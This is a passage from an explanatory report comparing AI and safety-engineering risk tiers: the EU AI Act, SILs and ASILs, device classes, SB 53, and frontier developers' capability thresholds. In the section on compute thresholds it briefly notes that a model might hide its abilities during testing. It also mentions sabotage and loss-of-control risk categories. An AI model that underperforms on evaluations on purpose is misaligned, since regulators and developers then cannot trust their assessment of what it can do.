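A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. In EU law, profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or finances. A program that scores loan applicants is profiling them, so it remains high-risk even if a bank employee makes every final decision. Since much of Annex III involves evaluating individuals, the exception is mostly useful for clerical tools. ADVANT Nctm, another law firm, lists classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations as examples, as long as the system does not assess the individual case.

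Providers decide for themselves whether their system is exempt from high-risk status. They must document their assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and national authorities can ask to see it. They must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission can add or change the conditions for exemption through secondary legislation.

The 2026 amendments kept the duty to register but shortened the entry. A provider no longer has to summarise why it considers the system not to be high-risk, or list the member states where the system is available. It still has to describe the system's purpose and name the condition it relies on. An outsider could find out that a company claims its recruitment tool is "preparatory", but not the company's reasons. EU legislators considered the shorter entry more proportionate, but it gives journalists, researchers and rejected applicants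 less material for challenging a doubtful claim.

### High-risk in name only

An AI system can be high-risk under either of Annex I's two sections. Section A includes toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. For products in this section, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own law.

Section B includes cars, aircraft and trains. The only parts of the Act that apply to these products are Article 6(1), which provides the high-risk label; Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests in real conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transitional periods and reviews. The Act's duties on risk management, training data and human oversight do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the laws for those products.

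Lane assistance in a car is a high-risk AI system to which most of the AI Act does not apply. Authorities must still approve each type of car before sale, and vehicle law has its own safety requirements. But the high-risk label alone doesn't show that the maker had to test its training data or design the system for human oversight.

Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the amendments moved it to Section B. The amended rules are more demanding for machinery than for aircraft. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must also keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. It is less clear how health and safety requirements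 will include the Act's protections for privacy and against discrimination.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, but their makers may still get some relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited where Section A laws already give equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. Parliament and the Council are negotiating a reform of device law that could go further, since the Commission's proposal would also move medical devices to Section B.

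The same label can therefore have quite different effects:

| AI system | High-risk? | Where its main AI requirements come from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Yes, under Annex III | The AI Act |
| Boiler AI whose failure could release carbon monoxide | Yes, under Annex I, Section A | The AI Act, alongside gas appliance law |
| Stroke software in device class IIb | Yes, under Annex I, Section A | The AI Act, alongside device law |
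| Camera system that stops an industrial robot | Yes, under Annex I, Section B, if machinery law requires an outside check | Machinery law, once the Commission has added them |
| Lane assistance in a car | Yes, under Annex I, Section B | Vehicle law, if and when the EU adds them |
| Thermostat that needs an outside check only for its radio | No | None of the high-risk requirements apply |

### The new dates and the unfinished guidelines

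The rules for uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products under Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The classification rules in Article 6 follow the same new timetable, except for the Commission's duty to issue guidelines, so companies are preparing for a classification that does not yet bind them.

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A recruitment program that a private company starts selling in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to an identical program first sold a month later.

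One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the others, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

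The Commission's guidelines on Article 6 are also unfinished. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so the May draft remains the best guide to its views. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

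The Commission will have to update the draft before adopting it, because the chapter on products was written before machinery moved and uses the old definition of a safety component and the old list of provisions that apply to Section B. It would help if the final version also settled whether an AI system is a safety component when its failure would damage only property.

### How the Act combines probability and severity

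Article 6 contains no formula for combining probability with severity. Gasiola and colleagues compare three readings (expected harm, severity-first and probability-first) that can put the same AI system in different tiers.

Suppose three AI systems have the following chances of harming a given user or applicant in a year, with severity on an invented scale:

| Harm | Probability | Severity | Expected harm |
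|---|---|---|---|
| A boiler AI causes fatal carbon monoxide poisoning | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| A recruitment tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| A toy plays a song the child dislikes | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

An expected-harm threshold of 0.002 would include the recruitment tool and the toy but not the boiler, as would a probability threshold of 1%. A severity threshold of 1 would include the boiler and the recruitment tool but not the toy, which matches how the AI Act treats them. No expected-harm threshold could do this, because the boiler has the lowest expected harm of the three.

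The Act's bans are the best evidence for the severity-first reading, which Gasiola and colleagues favour. With some exceptions, police may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public places, regardless of how often this would cause harm. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people do depend on probability, since they apply only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. Gasiola and colleagues regard probability as a second step, after legislators have decided that the possible harm is severe enough. They interpret Annex III in the same way, as a list of uses that could have severe effects, from which Article 6(3) then removes systems that are unlikely to cause them.

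This is less convincing for Article 6(3), because its four conditions describe the AI's role, not its error rate. A limited role can make harm less likely, but a provider can't qualify for the exemption by proving that a system with a larger role is very reliable. The argument also fits Annex III better than Article 6(1). The boiler AI is high-risk partly because gas appliance law requires an outside check. When EU legislators decide which products need such checks, they are supposed to consider how complex a product's design is and how it is made, as well as its risk. The AI Act adopts those decisions without reassessing severity.

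Gasiola and colleagues also think that legislators balanced harm against purpose and regulatory cost, choosing the lowest tier that makes the risk acceptable. This can explain why the Act does not regulate some risks, but it is hard to test because legislators never published how much weight they gave each factor. The Commission has not published a method for calculating risk either. It will need a way to compare risks if it wants to add a use to Annex III, because it must show that the new use is at least as risky as the existing ones.

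### Why harm to rights has no failure rate

An engineer can count how often a valve fails to close and set a target for that rate. To set a similar target for a recruitment tool, someone would have to decide what counts as a failure. Wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant is an obvious choice, but the overall rate of such errors can be low even when the tool discriminates.

Suppose 900 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply for jobs. One tool wrongly rejects 5% of each group, which is 45 men and five women. Another wrongly rejects 4% of the men and 14% of the women, which is 36 men and 14 women. Both tools reject 50 qualified people, so their overall failure rate is the same 5%, even though the second is almost three times as likely as the first to reject a qualified woman.

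Providers should measure errors separately for men and women, which would expose this problem. Doing so doesn't settle how large a difference is acceptable, and it doesn't help with harms that involve no error. A facial recognition system that correctly identifies everyone at a protest may interfere with privacy more than one that makes many mistakes. Greater accuracy would reduce wrongful identifications but could make surveillance more effective.

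Gasiola and colleagues identify further difficulties in measuring how severe such harm is. A loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, but it may make people fear future misuse or decide not to attend the next protest. The same interference can look different to the person affected, to a group and to society. Harm can also spread far from the AI system, so counting it would mean tracing outcomes for millions of people.

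Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms from low to very high, and regulators could base this ranking on court decisions about whether an interference with a right is proportionate. A ranking is enough for a severity threshold, because a regulator can require strict controls for everything above "medium". It isn't enough to calculate expected harm, because that requires multiplying a probability by a number, not a rank. Some researchers make the calculation possible by assigning numbers to the ranks, for example by making each one several times worse than the last, but the result then depends on the numbers they choose.

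## Systemic-risk models and company capability thresholds

A general-purpose AI model can rank job applicants, write poems and look for flaws in software, and its developer can't foresee most of what customers will do with it. The AI Act therefore classifies these models by what they can do rather than by how they are used. California, New York and the companies that build the models take a similar approach, but they disagree about how to measure ability and which abilities matter.

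### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Act's stricter class for models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to it if either of these conditions holds:

- It has "high impact capabilities", which the provider or the authorities evaluate with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks.
- The Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

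Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the systemic-risk class is relative. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the class may change as the technology advances and as society adapts. Unlike a safety function, which keeps its SIL when competitors build better ones, a model could leave the class because newer models had overtaken it, even if it could still help someone do just as much damage.

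Adaptation is a reasonable justification for this for hacking, because an old model is less dangerous once software makers have fixed the flaws it can find. It is a weaker justification for biological weapons, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than installing a security update.

The Act gives no benchmark score for high-impact capabilities, so in practice the boundary depends mostly on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For the usual kind of language model, a rough formula is:

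Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, so it is presumed to be a systemic-risk model.

Article 52 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, this argument should rest on the model's capabilities under the Commission's guidelines. A promise to monitor users closely would therefore probably not be enough. Under IEC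 62304, by contrast, safeguards outside the software can lower its class. If the Commission rejects the provider's argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, and types of input and output. Although the Act emphasises capability, the criteria also include the number of users, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

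All providers of general-purpose models must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering, as set out in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. No notified body has to approve a model before release.

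### Compute, revenue and harm in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU figure. The developer must count its own later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) towards the total.

SB 53 then sorts frontier developers by revenue. According to Secure Privacy, all of them must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The revenue test spares smaller companies some paperwork, but it doesn't measure risk. If a company with $400 million in revenue and one with $600 million released identical models, only the larger company would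 need a framework.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. The bill New York's legislature first passed in 2025 set the casualty threshold at 100 people and used the cost of a model's training compute to decide which developers it covered. Amendments then brought the law into line with California's, including its compute and revenue tests.

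These harm figures determine which risks a developer has to manage, not which models the laws cover. In SB 53, the billion dollars in harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped 10,000 criminals steal $200,000 each in separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposes another combination in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The policy would cover models above 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic (2026) says the policy aims to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and that the financial tests are meant to capture very large developers.

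### The case for and against compute thresholds

The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it before the model exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the AI Act's recitals, training takes so much planning that providers should know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. A capability test needs at least a partly trained model, and by then the developer may already have dangerous model weights to protect.

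A compute threshold also covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for. This matters because Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the 12 companies they assessed scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. They also warn that a model might hide its abilities during a test. It can't hide its training compute in the same way, although its developer could misreport the figure. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November 2026 open letter in which three civil society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including how much compute they use.

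The main objection is that compute becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. Pinsent Masons cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a challenge to the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, although V3 competed with leading models of its time.

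Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. Neither raising nor lowering the number would fix the problem, because a lower one would cover efficient models along with many older or weaker ones, and a higher one would exclude weak models but miss more of the efficient ones.

Later training can also change a model greatly while adding little to its total training compute. A company could fine-tune someone else's model for hacking with a thousandth of the original compute. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company normally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

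The hardest problem may be compute at the time of use, because a model can often do more with longer to work on a task. Anterola and colleagues discuss a test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Progress rose by up to 59% when the token budget increased from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at one budget might succeed at a larger one, even though its training compute is the same. This is also a problem for capability tests, because their results mean little unless the tester specifies the budget.

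These objections are strong if compute is meant to measure danger, but weaker if it is used only to select models for closer review. Article 51 comes close to the second use, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. SB 53 has no such correction, so a model below 10²⁶ operations is outside the law however capable it is.

### Risk tiers under the Code of Practice

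Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, each provider should define its own risk tiers. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a sample document for a developer, based on the Code's requirements.

The sample always covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each risk, the developer does the following:

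- It defines tiers by what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond its current models.
- It lists the safeguards that each tier needs.
- It estimates when its models may reach the next tier.
- It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it is.

In METR's example of a cyber tier, a model reaches the tier when it can solve, with a 50% success rate, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

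As METR points out, the Code doesn't prescribe this tier or any other. IEC 61508 also lets the company that runs the plant decide what risk is tolerable, but it defines SIL 2. Under the Code, one provider could set its cyber tier at tasks that take an expert eight hours, and another at tasks that take eight days. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would then have to judge whether both choices were adequate.

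Even the sample's security requirement is relative to other models. The developer needs strong protection against theft only if its model is at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. But it also means that another company can reduce the security the sample requires by publishing a powerful model.

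### Three companies' cyber thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and finds capability thresholds in nine of the 12. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and these frameworks later helped shape SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

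Anterola and colleagues compare how three leading developers treat cyberattacks:

| Company and version | Cyber threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Added harm |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Ability |
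| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Without human help, the model develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Ability |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | Not applicable |

A model that can carry out a whole attack on a well-defended company reaches OpenAI's "High" level even if only ten trusted employees can use it. It might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold under those conditions, because ten trusted employees are unlikely to cause much additional harm. If Google DeepMind let anyone download the model, the expected harm could rise greatly, even though the model's abilities would be the same.

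Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to the standard definition of risk but harder to check. A tester can measure whether a model completes an attack, but estimating the added harm requires predicting how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed and what the damage would cost. The threshold also has no figure for "severe".

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has a capability. No model completed the attack in the 32-step network test before 2026. GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. A threshold requiring a single success would include both models, while one requiring 50% reliability would seem to include only Mythos Preview. But ten attempts are too few to be sure. GPT-5.5's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so it could be above or below the 50% threshold.

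Anthropic's earlier policy had mentioned cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided, and the company dropped the category in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, still has no cyber threshold. It has four others:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
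- A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.
- AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, leading research teams.

The comparison understates Anthropic's coverage, because the company has a separate framework for complying with SB 53 that covers cyberattacks and sorts models into tiers. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and the SB 53 framework as its response to legal requirements. Someone who wants to know which tier a Claude model is in may therefore need to read both.

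Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. An unchanged model could cross the threshold if Anthropic gave it access to more of the company's systems. This resembles the AI Act's high-risk category, in which a new use can change a chatbot's risk class.

Most companies don't specify how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk. The scores involve judgement and cover only what companies had written by 2025, not what they did. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but a violation is hard to prove if the framework only promises to keep risk "acceptable" without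 defining the term.

Companies can also change what a threshold commits them to. Under its previous policy, Anthropic promised to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development. GovAI concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to admit what it won't do alone than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. But outsiders can now infer less about what the company is bound to do when a model crosses a threshold.

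### A threshold met on expected progress

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's policy provides two ways to meet it. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, with the trend likely to lead to even faster progress.

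Anthropic illustrates what doubling means with a year in which compute and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold. Together they make 9-fold progress. Double the pace means fitting two such years into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. More generally:

Progress in one year = 9^r

Here r is the pace relative to the baseline, and the threshold is r = 2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised version of this threshold among the policy changes since the previous report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated that its figures implied 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold progress instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk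 Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

A broader METR study of the situation in October found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. In Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to between 11-fold and 585-fold progress in a year. The measurements were therefore too uncertain to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

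On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the safety documentation for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

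Safety engineers routinely use forecasts to assign tiers, since they choose a SIL or an ASIL before they build the system. Waiting for proof would also be risky here, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only afterwards.

But outsiders can't check the forecast. When ENSEMBLE rated a truck's unintended braking, it published the speeds, distances and braking rates, so another engineer could dispute the result. Anthropic's filing, by contrast, does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that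 this evidence could help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models.

The consequences are also uncertain. Under the policy, Anthropic plans much stronger security, comprehensive records of AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behavior at this threshold. The policy also requires a full external review if a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The November announcement identified no such model, so it is unclear whether that requirement applies yet. Another commitment explicitly covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under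 control.

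## Where the definitions disagree

A recruitment tool is high-risk under the AI Act but has no integrity level. The stroke software is class II in the United States and could be class III in the EU. Some disagreements like these have a good explanation, some are contradictions, and some leave a harm that no scheme covers.

### Difference, conflict and gap

A difference is justified if some fact about the products or their surroundings explains it. Unlike an aeroplane in mid-flight, a refinery can usually shut down when something goes wrong, so its engineers can keep the shutdown system separate from the controls that run the plant. Quéré and Baufreton note that this separation is possible where a system can reach a safe state.

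Medical device law and the AI Act also differ because they cover different concerns. According to an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, device law concentrates on clinical safety and performance, while the AI Act adds requirements on matters such as bias and transparency. The 2026 amendments describe the relationship in much the same way. These concerns can overlap, though. If stroke software misses more strokes in women than in men, that is both poor clinical performance and bias.

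Two rules conflict when they cover the same object, use and harm but differ on how much proof the product needs. For example, Rule 11 read literally puts stroke software in class III, while the official guidance puts it in class IIb. A maker can still comply with both by meeting the stricter requirements, but this costs more.

A gap is a harm that no scheme covers. Suppose an employer's software rejects everyone who has taken more than a year off work, using a fixed rule that a manager wrote. Many of the rejected applicants will be mothers. Nobody is physically injured, so no integrity level applies, and software that only follows fixed human rules generally falls outside the AI Act. A program that learned the same rule from past hiring decisions would be high-risk under the Act. Discrimination and data protection law apply to both programs.

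### The schemes side by side

The five choices behind any set of tiers show where the schemes differ:

| Scheme | What it classifies | Harms it counts | How it combines probability and severity | Who decides the tier | What the strictest tier involves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A safety function | Injury, and damage to property or the environment | Compares the accident rate without the function to a tolerable rate | Engineers, using the operator's risk target | SIL 4: the lowest failure target and the strictest methods |
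| ISO 26262 | A hazardous event, then a safety goal | Injury from malfunctioning electronics | Fixed table of severity, exposure and controllability | The carmaker's engineers | ASIL D: the strictest methods and hardware target |
| IEC 62304 | Medical software | Injury | Assumes the software fails, then considers outside safeguards and severity | The maker | Class C: a detailed design for each unit of code |
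| EU device law | A device and its intended purpose | Harm to health | Mostly severity, for software that supports decisions | The maker, with a notified body's review above class I | Class III: a review of every device and usually a clinical investigation |
| US device law | A type of device and its intended use | Harm to health | Whether known controls can manage the risk | The FDA | Class III: normally premarket approval |
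| AI Act, high-risk systems | An AI system and its intended purpose | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | No formula; lists of products and uses | Legislators, although the provider states the purpose | One high tier below the bans, with duties on data, oversight and risk management |
| AI Act, systemic risk | A general-purpose model | Large-scale harm | Capability, which the Act presumes above a compute threshold | The Act's presumption or the Commission | Testing, security and incident reports |
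| California's SB 53 | A model and its developer | Catastrophic injury or damage | Compute, then the developer's revenue | Legislators | A published framework for catastrophic risk |
| Company frameworks | A model, and sometimes its use | Mainly catastrophic harm | Mostly capability thresholds | The developer | Safeguards that the company has promised |

Only IEC 61508 has its users choose a tolerable accident rate. The other schemes build that judgement into a table, a list or a threshold, or leave it vague.

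The last column shows why the strictest tiers are hard to compare. SIL 4 sets a failure target, while EU class III requires an outside review without one. The rules for general-purpose models are less settled than either. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. Providers can follow the Code of Practice instead, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

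### Converting ASIL to SIL

Suppliers who sell to several industries would like to convert one scale into the other. Published tables commonly pair ASIL A with SIL 1, ASIL B and C with SIL 2, and ASIL D with SIL 3, which leaves SIL 4 without a partner. ISO 26262 contains no such table. For the conversion to be reliable, four things would have to be true:

- Both scales grade the same kind of object.
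- Both count the same harms.
- Both combine probability and severity by the same rule.
- Both lead to the same failure targets and development work.

SILs and ASILs apply to only partly the same things. In a plant, a SIL often applies to a safety function that guards against a problem elsewhere, such as a valve that stops a tank from overflowing. An ASIL is usually based on the failure of something the car needs anyway, such as its brakes. The two scales are easiest to compare for functions in constant use, such as steering, because IEC 61508 then uses failures per hour, as ISO 26262 does in its hardware targets. A SIL based on failures per demand has no direct counterpart in ISO 26262.

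Both scales take injuries into account, but they treat large accidents differently. ISO 26262 assigns its highest severity class, S3, whether a crash kills one driver or 40 people in a coach. The process industry's example risk graph has separate categories for up to one expected death and for more than one, and a company can calibrate its graph to require more protection against bigger accidents. This is probably one reason why no ASIL corresponds to SIL 4.

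The rules for combining probability and severity differ most in how they treat people's chances of avoiding harm. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, three consultants contrast controllability in cars with the seemingly similar "possibility of avoidance" in machinery. The general public drives cars, whereas a factory can keep untrained people away from its machines. The process industry's risk graph also includes avoidance, but avoidance counts only under strict conditions, such as people having an hour to act.

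The credit given for a driver's response can change the rating a great deal. ENSEMBLE rated a truck's unintended braking ASIL B because almost all drivers behind could brake in the two seconds or so they had. Under the process industry's conditions, two seconds would earn no credit, and the same event would be ASIL D. The usual table converts ASIL B to SIL 2 and ASIL D to SIL 3, so the appropriate SIL depends on how much credit the engineers gave the driver. Readers can't tell this from the ASIL B rating alone, because an event with less severe injuries and less capable drivers can also be ASIL B.

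A SIL also depends on the accident rate that the plant's operator tolerates, so an ASIL can't correspond to one SIL unless someone specifies that rate.

The failure targets don't match the published pairs either. If the approximate hardware rates that Lohn lists for each ASIL are upper limits, they compare with the SIL ranges like this:

| ASIL | Dangerous hardware failures per hour | SIL with the same upper limit | Usual partner in published tables |
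|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁶ (a guide only) | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| C | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| D | 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | SIL 3 |

By this measure, every ASIL corresponds to a SIL one level higher than the published tables show. ASIL D and SIL 4 are still not equivalent, because each level also requires particular development methods, which differ between the two standards.

The consultants conclude that ASIL D is not exactly equivalent to SIL 3 or to performance level e, the strictest of the five levels for machine controls in ISO 13849. They recommend a gap analysis, which compares the evidence a supplier already has with the evidence the new standard requires. Their firm, Reynolds & Moore, sells help with this kind of analysis, but the failure rates and the truck example support their conclusion.

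### The case for a rough conversion

Engineers can reply that a rough conversion still helps when they want to reuse a part. A supplier with an ASIL D controller may want to know whether adapting it for an industrial robot is worth investigating, and a published table gives a quick first answer. Much of the earlier work is also likely to carry over. The Association for Advancing Automation article names requirements management, failure analysis and rigorous verification as examples.

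The cross-industry working group that Quéré and Baufreton represented gave this view some support in 2017. It said that a qualitative comparison of the strictest software levels "seems tractable" for industrial automation, cars, nuclear power and rail, whose standards all prescribe methods. It left open whether anyone could establish a numerical equivalence. Aviation is harder to include because its standard mainly sets objectives. For instance, the rail standard highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software, at its strictest level, while the aviation standard doesn't recommend them even at its strictest.

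The group did not expect industries to reuse each other's products at system level on a large scale, and without such reuse, conversion tables would be less valuable. Mobile robots have strengthened the case for reuse, since a company might want to use a car's perception module in a warehouse robot.

Even a perfect conversion wouldn't show that a part suits its new use. The consultants give the example of a sensor for machines that move at up to 2 metres per second, which would not suit a car travelling at 67 metres per second. If the sensor takes a tenth of a second to respond, the machine moves 20 centimetres and the car moves 6.7 metres. The sensor could fail equally rarely in both and still be too slow for the car. A conversion table is a reasonable way to choose parts to consider for reuse, but it isn't evidence that they comply.

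### Four products compared

| Product | Engineering level | Medical device class | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane assistance | An ASIL that depends on the hazardous event | None | High-risk, in Section B |
| Human detection in a robot cell | A SIL or performance level | None | High-risk if machinery law requires an outside check; in Section B since July 2026 |
| Stroke software | IEC 62304 class C, or A with sufficient outside safeguards | IIb or III in the EU, II in the US | High-risk, in Section A |
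| CV-screening tool | None | None | High-risk, under Annex III |

The rules for general-purpose models don't classify any of these products. If a company builds one of these products on such a model, those rules apply to the model and its provider, and any rules for the product also apply.

### Lane assistance

Suppose a malfunction in a lane-assistance system steers a car towards oncoming traffic on an ordinary road. This event has severity S3 and exposure E4. It is ASIL D if fewer than 90% of drivers could correct the steering, and ASIL B if at least 99% could. A manufacturer can therefore lower the level by limiting the steering force so that drivers can easily overrule it. A camera that works as specified but loses track of a faded lane marking falls instead under ISO 21448, which has no levels.

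The European Commission's draft guidelines use lane assistance as an example of a safety component. The maker may intend the feature only to make driving more pleasant, but it could cause a collision by steering unexpectedly. The Commission doesn't link this classification to an ASIL.

The AI Act could classify an AI component as high-risk because its failure endangers people, even if ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management for it. ISO 26262 requires no more than that for a potentially fatal event if most drivers are in the relevant situation less than once a year and at least 90% could avoid the harm.

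This is close to a conflict because the component, its use and the possible injury are the same. The disagreement has little practical effect for now because vehicle law is listed in Section B, where the high-risk label triggers few of the Act's duties. The main provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision, apply only to the extent that vehicle law has incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

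### Human detection in a robot cell

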